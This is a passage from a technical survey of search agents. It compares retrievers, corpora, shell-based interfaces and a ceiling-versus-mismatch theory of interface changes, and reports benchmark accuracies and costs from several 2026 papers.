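| Total Recall QA | GPT-6.1 Sol | 94.1% | 10.6% | 79.7% | 8.6 |
| | Gemma 4 31B | 66.2% | 17.0% | 82.7% | 12.4 |
| | Qwen 3.5 9B | 57.4% | 18.6% | 85.8% | 19.7 |
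| DeepSearchQA | GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.1% | 15.0% | 75.7% | 17.9 |
| | Gemma 4 31B | 38.0% | 17.4% | 68.1% | 21.5 |
| | Qwen 3.5 9B | 39.4% | 19.8% | 72.0% | 37.1 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-6.1 Sol | 94.6% | 17.2% | 90.2% | 6.7 |
| | Gemma 4 31B | 65.7% | 18.1% | 78.4% | 10.2 |
| | Qwen 3.5 9B | 70.1% | 19.7% | 83.9% | 17.0 |

A strong agent can thus answer most of these questions by searching half a billion documents with plain BM25. On the BrowseComp-Plus questions, Qwen made more than twice as many tool calls as Sol but grounded less than half as many of the hops, so too few tool calls don't explain the weaker agents' failures.

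Sol's accuracy is far higher than its evidence recall because many documents in ClimbMix support the same fact. The 80 BrowseComp-Plus questions have an average of 143 relevant documents each in ClimbMix, compared with 6.1 in the original corpus. If a question has three hops and 40 documents support each one, an agent that finds one document per hop has all the evidence it needs, but its recall is only 2.5%. The share of grounded hops is therefore a better measure of whether the agent found enough evidence.

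Sol's accuracy on these questions is higher than its share of grounded hops. About 30% of the hops only confirm an answer that the other hops already determine, so an agent can skip them. Sol also answered 52.5% of the questions without a search tool.

The Total Recall questions show the opposite pattern. Both open models grounded more hops than Sol but answered far fewer questions correctly, so finding documents can't have been their main difficulty. They may have combined the facts incorrectly, or Sol may have supplied missing facts from memory. On DeepSearchQA, the open models often gave incomplete lists. Accepting partial lists with no wrong entries raised Gemma's score by 15.5 points and Qwen's by 14.1, compared with 2.8 for Sol.

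These scores are weak evidence of how much the change of corpus itself hurt the agents' performance. Fewer than a tenth of the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions were carried over to ClimbMix, more than half of those were changed, and Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues did not run the same questions on the original corpus. Running the 37 unchanged questions there would allow a direct comparison. Each model was also run only once on each set of questions, so small differences, such as Qwen's one-question lead over Gemma on DeepSearchQA, mean little.

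The selection probably favours BM25 as well. A question stayed in only if agents using BM25 could ground every hop, so questions whose evidence BM25 could not retrieve are missing. The team acknowledges that dense retrievers or rerankers might have found the evidence for some of them. The remaining questions may also concern better-known facts, since a large web crawl had to cover every detail.

The relevance judgments are incomplete too. Claude models judged the documents, but when only the three tested agents had found a document, the models read it only if it matched a phrase pattern written for some hop. This left nearly 37,000 question-document pairs unjudged. Some of those documents could support a hop in unexpected words, and a new agent that found others like them would get no credit.

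### The same methods on three corpora

Vuong and colleagues ran the same three harnesses and three models on several corpora, so their results show whether the best method on BrowseComp-Plus is also the best elsewhere. The test sets included BrowseComp-Wikipedia and an earlier version of CMASS, released in August 2026, with 57 BrowseComp-Plus questions in their original wording.

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent*, built BrowseComp-Wikipedia from 232 BrowseComp questions that can be answered from English Wikipedia alone. They indexed 25,587,229 Wikipedia documents and labelled which pages contain enough evidence to answer each question. In their system, SIRA, a model writes BM25 queries that combine keywords with Wikipedia's category labels, such as *1927 births*. The model can check whether a category exists, but it cannot use search results to improve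 its queries. The researchers compared SIRA with agents that could search only Wikipedia, through Perplexity's search engine, for up to 100 turns.

With Claude Opus 4.6, SIRA had a labelled page among its first 100 for 36.1% of the questions, and the Perplexity agent did for 32.3%. With GPT-5.4, SIRA did for 18.5% and the Perplexity agent for 31.5%. SIRA did better with both models when only the first ten pages counted, but that comparison is uneven because SIRA could reorder its pages at the end, while the Perplexity agent's pages counted in the order they came up. The method also depends on Wikipedia's shared system of categories, which ordinary web pages lack.

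Vuong and colleagues used the same 232 questions with a smaller index of 6,083,989 articles. The table gives accuracy for their own harness, CORE, and for the two open-source harnesses.

| Model | Harness | BrowseComp-Plus (100,195 documents) | BrowseComp-Wikipedia (6 million) | ClimbMix, 57 questions (553 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Tongyi DeepResearch | 84.7% | 30.2% | 50.9% |
| | OpenResearcher | 91.5% | 42.7% | 56.1% |
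| | CORE | 94.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B | Tongyi DeepResearch | 65.7% | 17.2% | 24.6% |
| | OpenResearcher | 79.9% | 27.2% | 31.6% |
| | CORE | 80.1% | 28.4% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Tongyi DeepResearch | 77.7% | 22.4% | 33.3% |
| | OpenResearcher | 80.7% | 25.9% | 22.8% |
| | CORE | 87.1% | 34.1% | 35.1% |

CORE came first in all nine comparisons, and OpenResearcher came second in all but one. With Qwen3.8-27B on ClimbMix, OpenResearcher answered six fewer of the 57 questions correctly than Tongyi DeepResearch, and CORE led by only one question. The ranking of the harnesses therefore changed little across the comparisons, though three of the nine used only 57 questions.

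The open model that did better on BrowseComp-Plus did not always do better on the other corpora. In CORE, Qwen3.8-27B beat the Tongyi model on BrowseComp-Plus and Wikipedia but lost to it on ClimbMix, with 20 correct answers to Tongyi's 26. In OpenResearcher, Qwen was slightly ahead on BrowseComp-Plus and behind on the other two. The number of searches may explain the change. On ClimbMix, the Tongyi model searched more than 30 times per question in both of these harnesses, while Qwen searched fewer than 15 times. In the Tongyi DeepResearch harness, where both models searched about six times, Qwen won on all three corpora. Vuong and colleagues did not test this explanation by giving the models equal numbers of searches.

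Vuong and colleagues argue that better search matters more as the corpus grows. With GPT-5.4, CORE's lead over OpenResearcher rises from 3.5 points on BrowseComp-Plus to 8.6 on Wikipedia and 12.3 on ClimbMix. But OpenResearcher was already within 8.5 points of a perfect score on BrowseComp-Plus, which limited how large CORE's lead could be there. CORE removed 41% of OpenResearcher's wrong answers on BrowseComp-Plus, 15% on Wikipedia and 28% on ClimbMix, so by this measure its advantage did not increase steadily with corpus size.

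Every combination of model and harness except Qwen3.8-27B in OpenResearcher scored higher on ClimbMix than on Wikipedia, even though ClimbMix has about 90 times as many documents. Wikipedia usually covers a fact in one or two articles, and BrowseComp-Wikipedia has 1.7 relevant pages per question. The 57 ClimbMix questions have 117 per question, so an agent that misses one relevant page has many others to find. Because the questions also differ, it is impossible to tell how much of the gap is due to this repetition.

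The 57 questions are also among the 830 that Vuong and colleagues ran on the original corpus. Separate scores for those 57 would show how moving to ClimbMix affected each model and harness, but the paper gives only the overall figure.

### Evidence in another language

*Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (Lu, Zeng et al., 2026) changed the language of the evidence but kept the corpus the same size. Its benchmark, XBCP, uses the 830 English questions from BrowseComp-Plus and requires answers in English. GPT-5.4 translated the supporting documents, but not the distractors, into eleven languages: Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish, Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu.

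XBCP has two versions. The cross-lingual version keeps all the evidence for a question in one language, with about 70 questions for each of the twelve languages, including English. The multilingual version spreads the documents at random across the twelve languages, so a single question may need evidence in several. Expert annotators rated 200 translations per language for accuracy, fluency and completeness. Every average was above 4 out of 5, and the lowest were for accuracy in Zulu and Yoruba.

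| Model | Retriever | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, multilingual | Accuracy, cross-lingual | Evidence recall, original | Evidence recall, cross-lingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | BM25 | 45.1% | 18.6% | 17.5% | 51.1% | 18.5% |
| | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 64.7% | 48.8% | 42.3% | 72.8% | 53.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | BM25 | 22.7% | 5.9% | 5.4% | 31.2% | 8.2% |
| | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 38.1% | 14.6% | 15.2% | 48.2% | 28.9% |
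| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | BM25 | 21.7% | 5.4% | 5.2% | 24.1% | 6.1% |
| | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 38.6% | 18.2% | 18.0% | 43.1% | 26.7% |

Even the best pairing, DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the dense retriever, lost about a third of its accuracy in the cross-lingual version. One question in twelve still has its evidence in English, which makes the average losses look slightly smaller than they are. Without those questions, DeepSeek's cross-lingual score would be 39.6%.

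BM25's performance fell most because an English query shares few words with a translated page, especially one in a different alphabet. A German page can keep a name such as *Penhale* in its English spelling, but a Korean page will usually write it in Korean script. With BM25, DeepSeek's searches found 21.7% of the German evidence and 0.7% of the Korean. DeepSeek might have avoided some of this loss by writing queries in Korean. The low recall suggests that it rarely did so, or that the retriever handled Korean text badly.

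Training a dense retriever on many languages did not guarantee good results either. On the original corpus, gpt-oss-20B reached 20.8% accuracy with Multilingual-E5-large and 15.2% with BM25. On the cross-lingual corpus, its accuracy was only 3.4% with Multilingual-E5-large and 3.5% with BM25. The mixture of languages may itself be a problem for dense retrievers, if they tend to rank English distractors above translated evidence for an English query.

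The agents searched more when the evidence was in another language. DeepSeek went from 28.5 searches per question with the dense retriever to 34.9 in the cross-lingual version, and gpt-oss-120B from 25.4 to 30.5. The extra searches didn't make up for the drop in score. In a separate test, gpt-oss-20B at high reasoning effort searched 28.7 times per cross-lingual question and scored 15.2%, the same as it did on the original corpus at low effort with two searches.

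The agents' confidence and citations also became less reliable. Calibration error, the gap between an agent's stated confidence and how often it is right, rose from 11.9% to 19.4% for DeepSeek and from 42.5% to 57.5% for gpt-oss-120B. The share of gpt-oss-120B's cited documents that were real evidence fell from 50.9% to 26.3%. In most cases where it cited no document containing the answer, its searches had not returned one, and it cited related English pages instead.

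Lu and colleagues then gave three of the models all the supporting documents, so they didn't need to search. gpt-oss-120B scored 85.3% on translated evidence from the cross-lingual version, compared with 94.7% on the English originals. Qwen3.6 lost 4.7 points and gpt-oss-20B lost 12.8. The losses were larger with the search tool, so most of the harm probably came from failing to find the evidence, and less from misreading it. Translation errors could explain some of the apparent misreading. When the question and instructions were also translated, so that everything was in one language, the two gpt-oss models lost another five to six points.

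Accuracy varied widely between languages. With the dense retriever, DeepSeek correctly answered 58.0% of the questions with German evidence, 51.4% with Chinese, 34.8% with Swahili and 20.3% with Japanese. Each language has its own questions, so some of this variation is chance. But Japanese was also among the three lowest languages for Qwen3.6 and both gpt-oss models with the same retriever, even though far more training text is available in Japanese than in Swahili. Qwen3.6 did worse on the four African languages, which have little training text, mainly because of retrieval. It averaged 10.9% on them and 18.4% on the seven other languages when it had to search, but 87.3% and 89.7% when it received the documents directly.

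## What happens when the search box is replaced by a different interface?

With the same model and documents, a new interface can raise or lower an agent's score, sometimes by tens of points. The result depends on what the interface lets the agent do and whether the agent uses it well. An agent may ignore a useful new tool, or choose badly because familiar information appears in a different order.

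### A tool for opening documents

Chen and colleagues made a small change to the BrowseComp-Plus interface by adding a tool that returns a whole document instead of its first 512 tokens. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%, while Qwen3-32B's rose only from 10.4% to 11.7%, a gain of 11 correct answers out of 830.

GPT-4.1 used the new tool much more than Qwen3-32B did. It opened 1.85 documents per question, while Qwen3-32B opened about one for every four questions. The gain per document opened was about the same for both models. Qwen3-32B can make good use of full documents, since it answered 83.3% of the questions when Chen and colleagues placed the supporting documents in its context. It probably gained little because it seldom used the tool. It also searched only about once per question, so it had few promising documents to open.

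### Searching with shell commands

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, removed the search tool altogether. In their method, direct corpus interaction (DCI), the corpus is a set of text files on a disk. The agent explores them through a shell, the command line that programmers use to run programs. There is no index and no ranking. The main command is grep, which prints every line that contains a given pattern, and the agent can pass the output of one command to another. In the invented lighthouse example, it could write:

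`grep -r "Penhale" corpus | grep "lessons"`

The first half of the command prints every line in the corpus that contains *Penhale*, and the second half keeps only those that also contain *lessons*. The command finds the newspaper notice about cello lessons and none of the music teachers' handbooks that could rank above it under BM25. But if the agent had guessed *taught* instead of *lessons*, it would have missed the notice. A common word causes the opposite problem, because grep prints thousands of matching lines without putting the best ones first.

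Li and colleagues built two versions. One runs Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with web access turned off. The other runs GPT-5.4-nano in a harness with only a shell and a file reader. Because shell output can quickly fill a model's context, the second harness truncates long results and clears old ones.

On all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions, Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 69.0% with the standard search tool and Qwen3-Embedding-8B to 80.0% with the shell, while the total cost fell from $1,440 to $1,016. On 100 questions, GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy rose from 45% to 73% with the shell, but its cost per question doubled from 5 to 10 cents.

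The shell did not help by finding more of the evidence. GPT-5.4-nano found 28.0% of the gold documents (those that contain the answer) with the shell and 56.7% with the dense retriever. It found at least one gold document for 70 of the 100 questions with the shell and for 74 with the retriever. Sonnet 4.6 answered 176 questions correctly with the shell but incorrectly with the search tool. For 142 of these, the search tool had returned at least one gold document, and for 59 it had returned all of them.

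Li and colleagues attribute this to the interface's "resolution". A shell lets the agent search for an exact phrase inside a document, read the surrounding lines and use a new name from them in its next search. They measured how narrowly an agent isolates a passage within the gold documents it finds, and GPT-5.4-nano scored 48.4 with the shell and 21.7 with the dense retriever. This measure favours grep by design, since grep prints single lines and the retriever returns 512 tokens at a time.

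Much of the gain may simply come from the shell letting the agent read any part of a document, while the standard search tool shows only the opening. *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* offers a fairer comparison, because its search agent also had a tool for opening documents. On 100 questions, GPT-5.4-nano scored 65% with BM25 and this tool, and 71% with the shell. In Li and colleagues' test, it had scored 32% with BM25 and 73% with the shell. The shell's lead therefore fell from 41 points to six. The two teams may have used different questions and BM25 settings, but the shell's score hardly changed between the tests.

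The file names also help. Li and colleagues stored the pages in folders named after websites, with each page's title as its file name. One question is about a football match that ended 1–0 before fewer than 35,000 spectators, with one yellow card. Sonnet 4.6 listed the first 30 files in the folder for ESPN's British site and found a match report titled "England 1-0 Belgium". The report was there because Chen and colleagues built the corpus around the benchmark's questions. On a real website with a million pages, a list of 30 file names would rarely include the right match.

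The agent can get most of the gain without a full shell. With only grep and a file reader, GPT-5.4-nano scored 61%. It made about as many tool calls as with the dense retriever and cost less. The full shell added 12 points but nearly tripled the cost. Most of the agent's shell commands searched for a pattern and showed the first few matches, and about 2% were short Python programs it wrote.

The models are probably already familiar with the shell, even if it is a new way to search this benchmark. Developers train current models heavily on programming tasks, which routinely involve searching files with grep. Sonnet 4.6 may have had more practice with a shell than with a tool that returns five truncated documents, so part of the gain could come from familiarity.

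Li and colleagues also report that the DCI agent averaged 83.0% on six sets of general-knowledge questions, compared with 52.3% for the best earlier search agent. But the DCI agent ran Sonnet 4.6 and the earlier one ran an open model with 14 billion parameters, so the difference in scores is weak evidence about the interface.

### Larger collections and bounded folders

A grep command over the whole corpus reads all the text each time it runs, while an indexed retriever just looks up the query's words or vectors. If a disk reads three gigabytes per second, one command would take about a second on BrowseComp-Plus, which holds about 3.2 gigabytes of text, and about nine minutes on ClimbMix, which has roughly 400 billion tokens. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues call for tests of such interfaces at that scale.

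Li and colleagues tested much smaller increases, using Sonnet 4.6 on 100 questions. Doubling the corpus to 200,000 documents by adding web pages lowered accuracy by 13.6 points and raised the number of tool calls per question from 38.5 to 86.9. With 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%, and 20 runs reached the limit on tool calls. The agent probably needed more calls because each pattern matched more irrelevant lines, since slow scans alone would not make it issue more commands.

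*Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* reports a different kind of failure, in which the agent runs out of time. With a million documents, GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy with the shell fell from 71% to 60%, and 33 of the 100 runs reached the 90-minute limit. The agent therefore answered 60 of the other 67 questions (90%) correctly. Those were probably the easier questions, but running out of time still seems to have lowered its accuracy more than wrong answers did. The team ran the experiment on a MacBook Air, with up to four questions at once, so accuracy might have fallen less on a faster machine.

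RISE, a system proposed in the same paper, limits how much text the shell must scan. The agent first sends one or more queries to BM25. The software copies the 1,000 top-ranked documents for each query into a working folder and shows the agent a preview of the top ten. The agent then runs shell commands in this folder and can search again to add documents. By the end of a question, the folder usually holds 7,600 to 10,400 files, a number that depends on the searches rather than the size of the corpus.

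RISE also adds a table of contents with line numbers above the original text of each document. GPT-5.4-nano proposes the sections in advance, for about $140 across the whole corpus. In one case, a question mentioned a paper's acknowledgements. The agent found them listed at lines 259 to 265 and read only those lines to check the clue.

The table gives each model's accuracy and cost per question on the original corpus. All models answered the same 100 questions, and all searches used BM25.

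| Interface | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search tool and document opener | 73% ($0.61) | 68% ($0.46) | 65% ($0.06) |
| Shell over the whole corpus | 60% ($0.52) | 78% ($1.10) | 71% ($0.20) |
| RISE without tables of contents | 75% ($0.37) | 77% ($0.34) | 64% ($0.06) |
| RISE with tables of contents | 78% ($0.38) | 78% ($0.28) | 68% ($0.05) |

With GPT-5.4-mini, RISE matched the unrestricted shell at a quarter of the cost. The shell did badly with Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro because 18 runs hit the time limit, even though it had a longer limit than RISE and could make three times as many model calls. The tables of contents added one to four points, which is too little to be sure of with 100 questions.

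With GPT-5.4-mini, RISE beat the search tool by nine points even without tables of contents, mainly because more of its runs produced an answer. BM25 returned about 78% of the gold documents in both cases. Twelve runs with the search tool ended without an answer, some because the model's context was full, compared with one RISE run. Among the runs that produced an answer, accuracy was almost the same, at 77% and 78%. RISE keeps most of the text in a folder outside the context, which probably helped the agent finish.

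With a million documents, RISE without tables of contents scored 83% with MiMo, 81% with GPT-5.4-mini and 65% with GPT-5.4-nano, all slightly higher than before the corpus was enlarged. The researchers think the added pages may have improved BM25's word weights, as Chen and colleagues suggested for their own enlarged corpus. The search tool scored 70%, 70% and 61% with the same three models. The team did not generate tables of contents for the added pages, so the value of the tables in a larger corpus is unknown.

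RISE still depends on its retriever, because the agent cannot grep a document that BM25 never put in the folder. *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) describes using ranking as more than a filter. An embedding model ranks the documents, and the pattern search scans them in that order, so matches from the highest-ranked documents appear first.

### The same search in different harnesses

*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi et al., 2026) compares grep with a dense retriever on 116 questions from LongMemEval, a test of whether a model can recall facts from long chat histories. The experiments cover ten combinations of five models and four harnesses: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the paper's own harness, Chronos. In some runs the harness put search results directly in the model's context, and in others it wrote them to a file that the agent had to open or search.

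When the results went directly into the context, grep beat the dense retriever in all ten combinations. This fits the task, since the answers are often dates, counts or preferences that someone stated word for word in a chat. When the results went to a file, grep won in only five. Accuracy with grep fell in nine combinations and stayed the same in the other. GPT-5.4 in Codex dropped from 93.1% to 55.2% with the same search method and chat histories. Sen and colleagues suggest that the agent often failed to open the file and use its contents.

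They also report a large difference between harnesses. With grep, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% in Chronos and 76.7% in Claude Code. But before the model began, Chronos gave it 15 results from the dense retriever and advice suited to the type of question. The grep runs in Chronos were therefore not purely lexical, and the model started with evidence it may have lacked in Claude Code.

A second experiment in the same paper casts doubt on the size of this gap. Sen and colleagues varied the number of irrelevant chat sessions, and the largest setting used the full history, as in the first experiment. At that setting, Opus 4.6 with grep scored 94.0% in Claude Code and 89.7% in Chronos, reversing the order of the two harnesses. Claude Haiku 4.5 with grep in Claude Code scored 81.9%, up from 55.2% in the first experiment. The paper does not explain these differences. Unless the set-up changed in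 some unreported way, scores can vary between runs by more than the reported gap between harnesses. The 38-point drop in Codex is larger than either discrepancy, but it needs repeating too.

### Ceiling and mismatch

If an agent scores lower with a new interface, the interface may be worse, or the agent may be using a better interface badly. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (Mu, Shen and Shu, 2026) gives a formula that separates these two explanations. The paper models an interface $I$ as a process that turns the state of a task, $s$, into text for the model, translates the model's output into an action $a$, and carries it out. A model with weights $\theta$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\Pi_{\theta,I}(a\mid s)$. These probabilities make up the agent's policy, which can change when the interface changes, even if the weights do not.

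The return $J$ of a policy $\Pi$ is its expected reward, minus a penalty for departing from a reference policy:

$$J_I(\Pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,(r_t-\tau p_t)\Big],\qquad p_t=\log\Pi(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi_I^{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Here $t$ counts the agent's decisions, and $r_t$ is the reward for decision $t$, minus any cost. The term $p_t$ is positive when the agent was more likely to take the action than the reference policy $\pi_I^{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the model's policy before training. The discount $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, gives later steps less weight, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. Reinforcement learning often uses such penalties to keep a model from drifting too far from its starting point.

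Let $\Pi_I^*$ be the policy with the highest return. The ceiling $C(I)$ is the return of that policy, and the mismatch $M(\theta,I)$ is the return that the actual agent loses by choosing differently:

$$J_I(\Pi_{\theta,I})=C(I)-M(\theta,I)$$

$$M(\theta,I)=\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\Big[\text{KL}\big(\Pi_{\theta,I}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\Pi_I^*(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

The distribution $d$ gives more weight to states the agent reaches more often, with later visits discounted. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_a \Pi_{\theta,I}(a\mid s)\log\frac{\Pi_{\theta,I}(a\mid s)}{\Pi_I^*(a\mid s)}$. It is zero when the agent chooses actions with the same probabilities as the optimal policy, and it grows when the agent often takes actions that the optimal policy rarely takes.

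An agent's return is, by definition, the best possible return minus a shortfall, the mismatch $M$. If the agent makes a single decision in state $s$ and the optimal policy makes every later one, the expected loss is exactly $\tau$ times the KL divergence in that state. $M$ is the discounted sum of these losses along the agent's own path. Training with a fixed interface can change only $M$, while a new interface can change both $M$ and the best possible return.

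In an invented example, a search agent makes one decision, to search again or open a document. With the old interface, searching again leads to a correct answer 80% of the time and opening a document 40% of the time. A new interface shortens the search results but improves the document reader, so searching again now leads to a correct answer 30% of the time and opening a document 90% of the time. Let $\tau$ be 0.2, and let the reference policy choose each action half the time. Because there is only one decision, $\gamma$ is 0.

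The optimal policy chooses each action $a$ in proportion to $\pi^{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\tau}$, where $r(a)$ is the chance of a correct answer after taking action $a$. With the old interface, this policy searches again 88% of the time. Suppose the agent learns exactly this policy in training and keeps it when the interface changes.

| Situation | Ceiling | Mismatch | Return | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
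| Old interface | 0.687 | 0 | 0.687 | 75% |
| New interface, before further training | 0.771 | 0.465 | 0.306 | 37% |
| New interface, after ideal further training | 0.771 | 0 | 0.771 | 87% |

The new interface is better, but the existing agent's score halves with it because the agent still searches again 88% of the time. A developer who tested only that agent would reject the interface.

Mu and colleagues also divide an agent's error after such a move into three parts. They give each action an optimal score, $F_I^*(s,a)=Q_I^*(s,a)+\tau\log\pi_I^{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)$. $Q_I^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ and then acting optimally. Only the differences between scores affect the agent's choices, so they subtract the average score in each state and write the result as $\bar F_I^*$. The agent's own scores, $\hat F_{\theta,I}$, come from applying the same subtraction to $\tau\log\Pi_{\theta,I}$.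 Mu and colleagues call them the readout, since they show the preferences that the model expresses through a given interface. For a move from interface 1 to interface 2,

$$\hat F_{\theta,2}-\bar F_2^*=\underbrace{(\bar F_1^*-\bar F_2^*)}_{\text{target shift}}+\underbrace{(\hat F_{\theta,1}-\bar F_1^*)}_{\text{training residual}}+\underbrace{(\hat F_{\theta,2}-\hat F_{\theta,1})}_{\text{readout drift}}$$

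The target shift is the new interface's effect on which actions are best. It accounts for the whole error in the invented example, where opening a document became the better choice. The training residual is any error the agent already made with the old interface, such as a habit of answering too soon. Readout drift is a change in the agent's preferences caused by the new interface. For example, if the new interface shows titles after the text instead of before it, the agent might open a different document, even though the best one to open is the same.

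These errors can reinforce or cancel each other. An agent that searched too often with the old interface might, by luck, do well with a new one where extra searches help.

### Experiments on small web pages

Mu and colleagues tested the theory on three kinds of task from MiniWoB++, a set of simple web pages for training agents. In two, the agent ticks boxes that match requested words or their synonyms. In the third, it clicks five numbers in ascending order, and the remaining numbers disappear after the first click. The model was Qwen3.5-2B, which has about two billion parameters. The prompt listed every possible action with a one-letter code, so the researchers could read the model's exact probability for each action. The tasks were small enough to calculate the optimal policy.

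After training with an interface that allows one click at a time, the model completed 85.0% of the test tasks. Each observation was a list of named fields containing the instruction, the state of the page and the available actions. Mu and colleagues then reversed only the order of these fields. The contents, actions, rewards and reference policy stayed the same, so the optimal decisions did too. Success fell to 19.2%, and the model's preferred action changed in 52% of the states. The ceiling remained at about 0.44, while the mismatch rose from 0.015 to 0.484.

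Some format changes did less damage. Showing the action menu as a list of records resulted in 86.0% success. Reassigning the one-letter codes to different actions reduced success to between 57.1% and 68.2%, depending on the assignment. The optimal decisions stayed the same in all of these tests, so readout drift caused the entire change in performance.

The researchers also trained a separate version of the model with each of six interfaces and tested every version with all six. On each interface, the version trained with it came closest to the optimal action scores, so training had made the model's preferences specific to the interface.

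### When further training reverses the result

One of the six interfaces let the model make two clicks in a single decision. When the model trained on single clicks switched to this interface, its success rate fell from 85.0% to 72.9%. The ceiling rose by 0.012, but the mismatch rose by 0.123. After 1,024 more training updates with the new interface, the model reached 88.2%. The same number of additional updates with the old interface left it at 83.4%, so more training alone doesn't explain the improvement.

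The theory gives the point at which a rejected interface becomes the better choice. Let $\theta_0$ be the original weights and $\theta_1$ the weights after training with the new interface. The retrained agent does better than the original agent did with the old interface if

$$M(\theta_1,2)<C(2)-J_1(\Pi_{\theta_0,1})$$

The right-hand side, the new ceiling minus the original return, was 0.027 for the two-click interface. The mismatch was 0.137 before the extra training and 0.019 after it. If the right-hand side is zero or negative, no amount of training can make the new interface worthwhile, because a mismatch cannot be negative.

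The six interfaces allow 30 possible moves from one to another, and 22 of them lowered the trained model's return at first. In 13 of these, even the best possible policy with the new interface could not have beaten the original return. Mu and colleagues retrained the model for the other nine. Seven of those moves raised the best possible return, and all seven ended with a higher return than before the move. The other two lowered the best possible return and gained nothing. Testing the existing model without retraining it therefore led to the wrong decision in seven of the 22 cases.

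A higher return does not always mean more completed tasks, because the return also includes a penalty for departing from the reference policy. One of the seven successful moves lowered task success by half a point. The ceiling can also rise without new tools. One interface added only written instructions, which changed what the reference model tended to do and therefore the penalty.

### Applying the theory to search agents

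These experiments used a small model that clicked on simple web pages, with at most ten decisions per task, so applying the results to search agents is an inference. A two-billion-parameter model trained on a single layout may be unusually sensitive to the order of its input, and the change might barely affect a large model trained on many formats. A search agent can also write any query, so nobody can list all its actions or calculate its optimal policy.

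Mu and colleagues did make estimates for a more realistic case, in which Qwen3.5-9B worked on command-line tasks in five coding harnesses. Its accuracy ranged from 47.9% to 64.1%. They used a stronger model, GPT-5.6-luna, in place of the unknown optimal policy. Subtracting the estimated mismatch from the estimated ceiling put the harnesses in the correct order, which neither estimate did alone. But the estimates came from only three tasks, and the top two harnesses were almost tied, at 0.297 and 0.296.

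The harness with the lowest accuracy, DeepAgents, also had the largest estimated total mismatch. Its mismatch per decision was close to that of the best harness, Terminus-2, but the model made nearly three times as many decisions with DeepAgents. Search agents often make dozens of tool calls per question, so if they behave similarly, a slightly unsuitable interface could reduce their accuracy a lot.

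The theory may also explain the document-opening experiment. The new tool probably raised the ceiling by letting Qwen3-32B see text that the search results had cut off. But the model seldom opened documents, which would count as mismatch, so its score hardly changed. Training it to open promising documents might have produced a much larger gain.

*GrepSeek* (2026) provides some evidence from search itself. It trained an agent to explore a corpus with shell commands, and the agent achieved the best result on five of eight question-answering benchmarks. Its overall score of 0.523 was significantly higher than that of the best agent using a dense retriever. Training can therefore make an agent with a shell interface competitive with a trained search agent. A direct test of the theory would also need the same model's scores with both interfaces before training, to show whether it started out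 worse with the shell.

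## Does search skill learned in one environment carry over to another?

Training on a made-up or stored collection of documents usually improves an agent's results on real documents and the live web. Agents also keep habits from training, such as how often they search, in environments where those habits no longer fit. Most experiments change the documents but leave the search tool largely the same, so there is less evidence about what happens when the retriever changes.

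### How reinforcement learning trains a search agent

During training, the model attempts the same question several times. Each time it writes its own queries, reads the results and gives an answer, which a program compares with a reference. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the better attempts. Most of the agents below learned through group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it, which judges each attempt against the others at the same question. If $G$ attempts earn rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, attempt $i$ has the advantage

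$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of the rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation. A positive advantage raises the probability of everything the model wrote in that attempt, including its queries, and a negative one lowers it. The calculation leaves out the text of the search results, which the model did not write. If one attempt in eight is right, its advantage is about 2.6, and the other seven have about −0.4 each. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

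In the simplest version of training, the reward depends only on the final answer, so training also reinforces useless queries that happened to come before a correct one. Which search habits lead to correct answers depends on the documents and the retriever.

The model needs something to search during these attempts. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes an agent trained with live services: Google search, a tool that fetches web pages and a search engine for scientific papers. Some developers instead index a stored collection on their own machines, as Search-R1's did with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Others build a simulated environment, which may describe an invented world or hold pages copied from the web.

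Live search is expensive because training repeats it so often. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) calculate in *SearchGym* that one pass through 30,000 questions, with eight attempts each and three searches per attempt, takes 720,000 searches and costs more than $500. Agents that search for longer cost far more to train. *Introducing DR Tulu 2* (Allen Institute for AI, 2026) reports that a single training run can generate about 10 million queries. In its experiments, search fees were $4,548 on the live web and $17.52 in a simulated environment. Each attempt waited an average of 186 seconds for live results and 0.8 seconds for simulated ones.

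### From a fictional world to real documents

*PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Saravana Selvam and colleagues, 2026) trained agents in a world that contains no real facts. A program generates 1,000 fictional people, links them by family and friendship, and fills in a template to write an article about each. It then generates questions of up to seven hops, such as "Who is the sister of the friend of Alice's parent?", and derives the answers from the links. No person or language model writes any of the material. The agents trained on about 55,000 of these questions, with a dense retriever that returned three articles per query.

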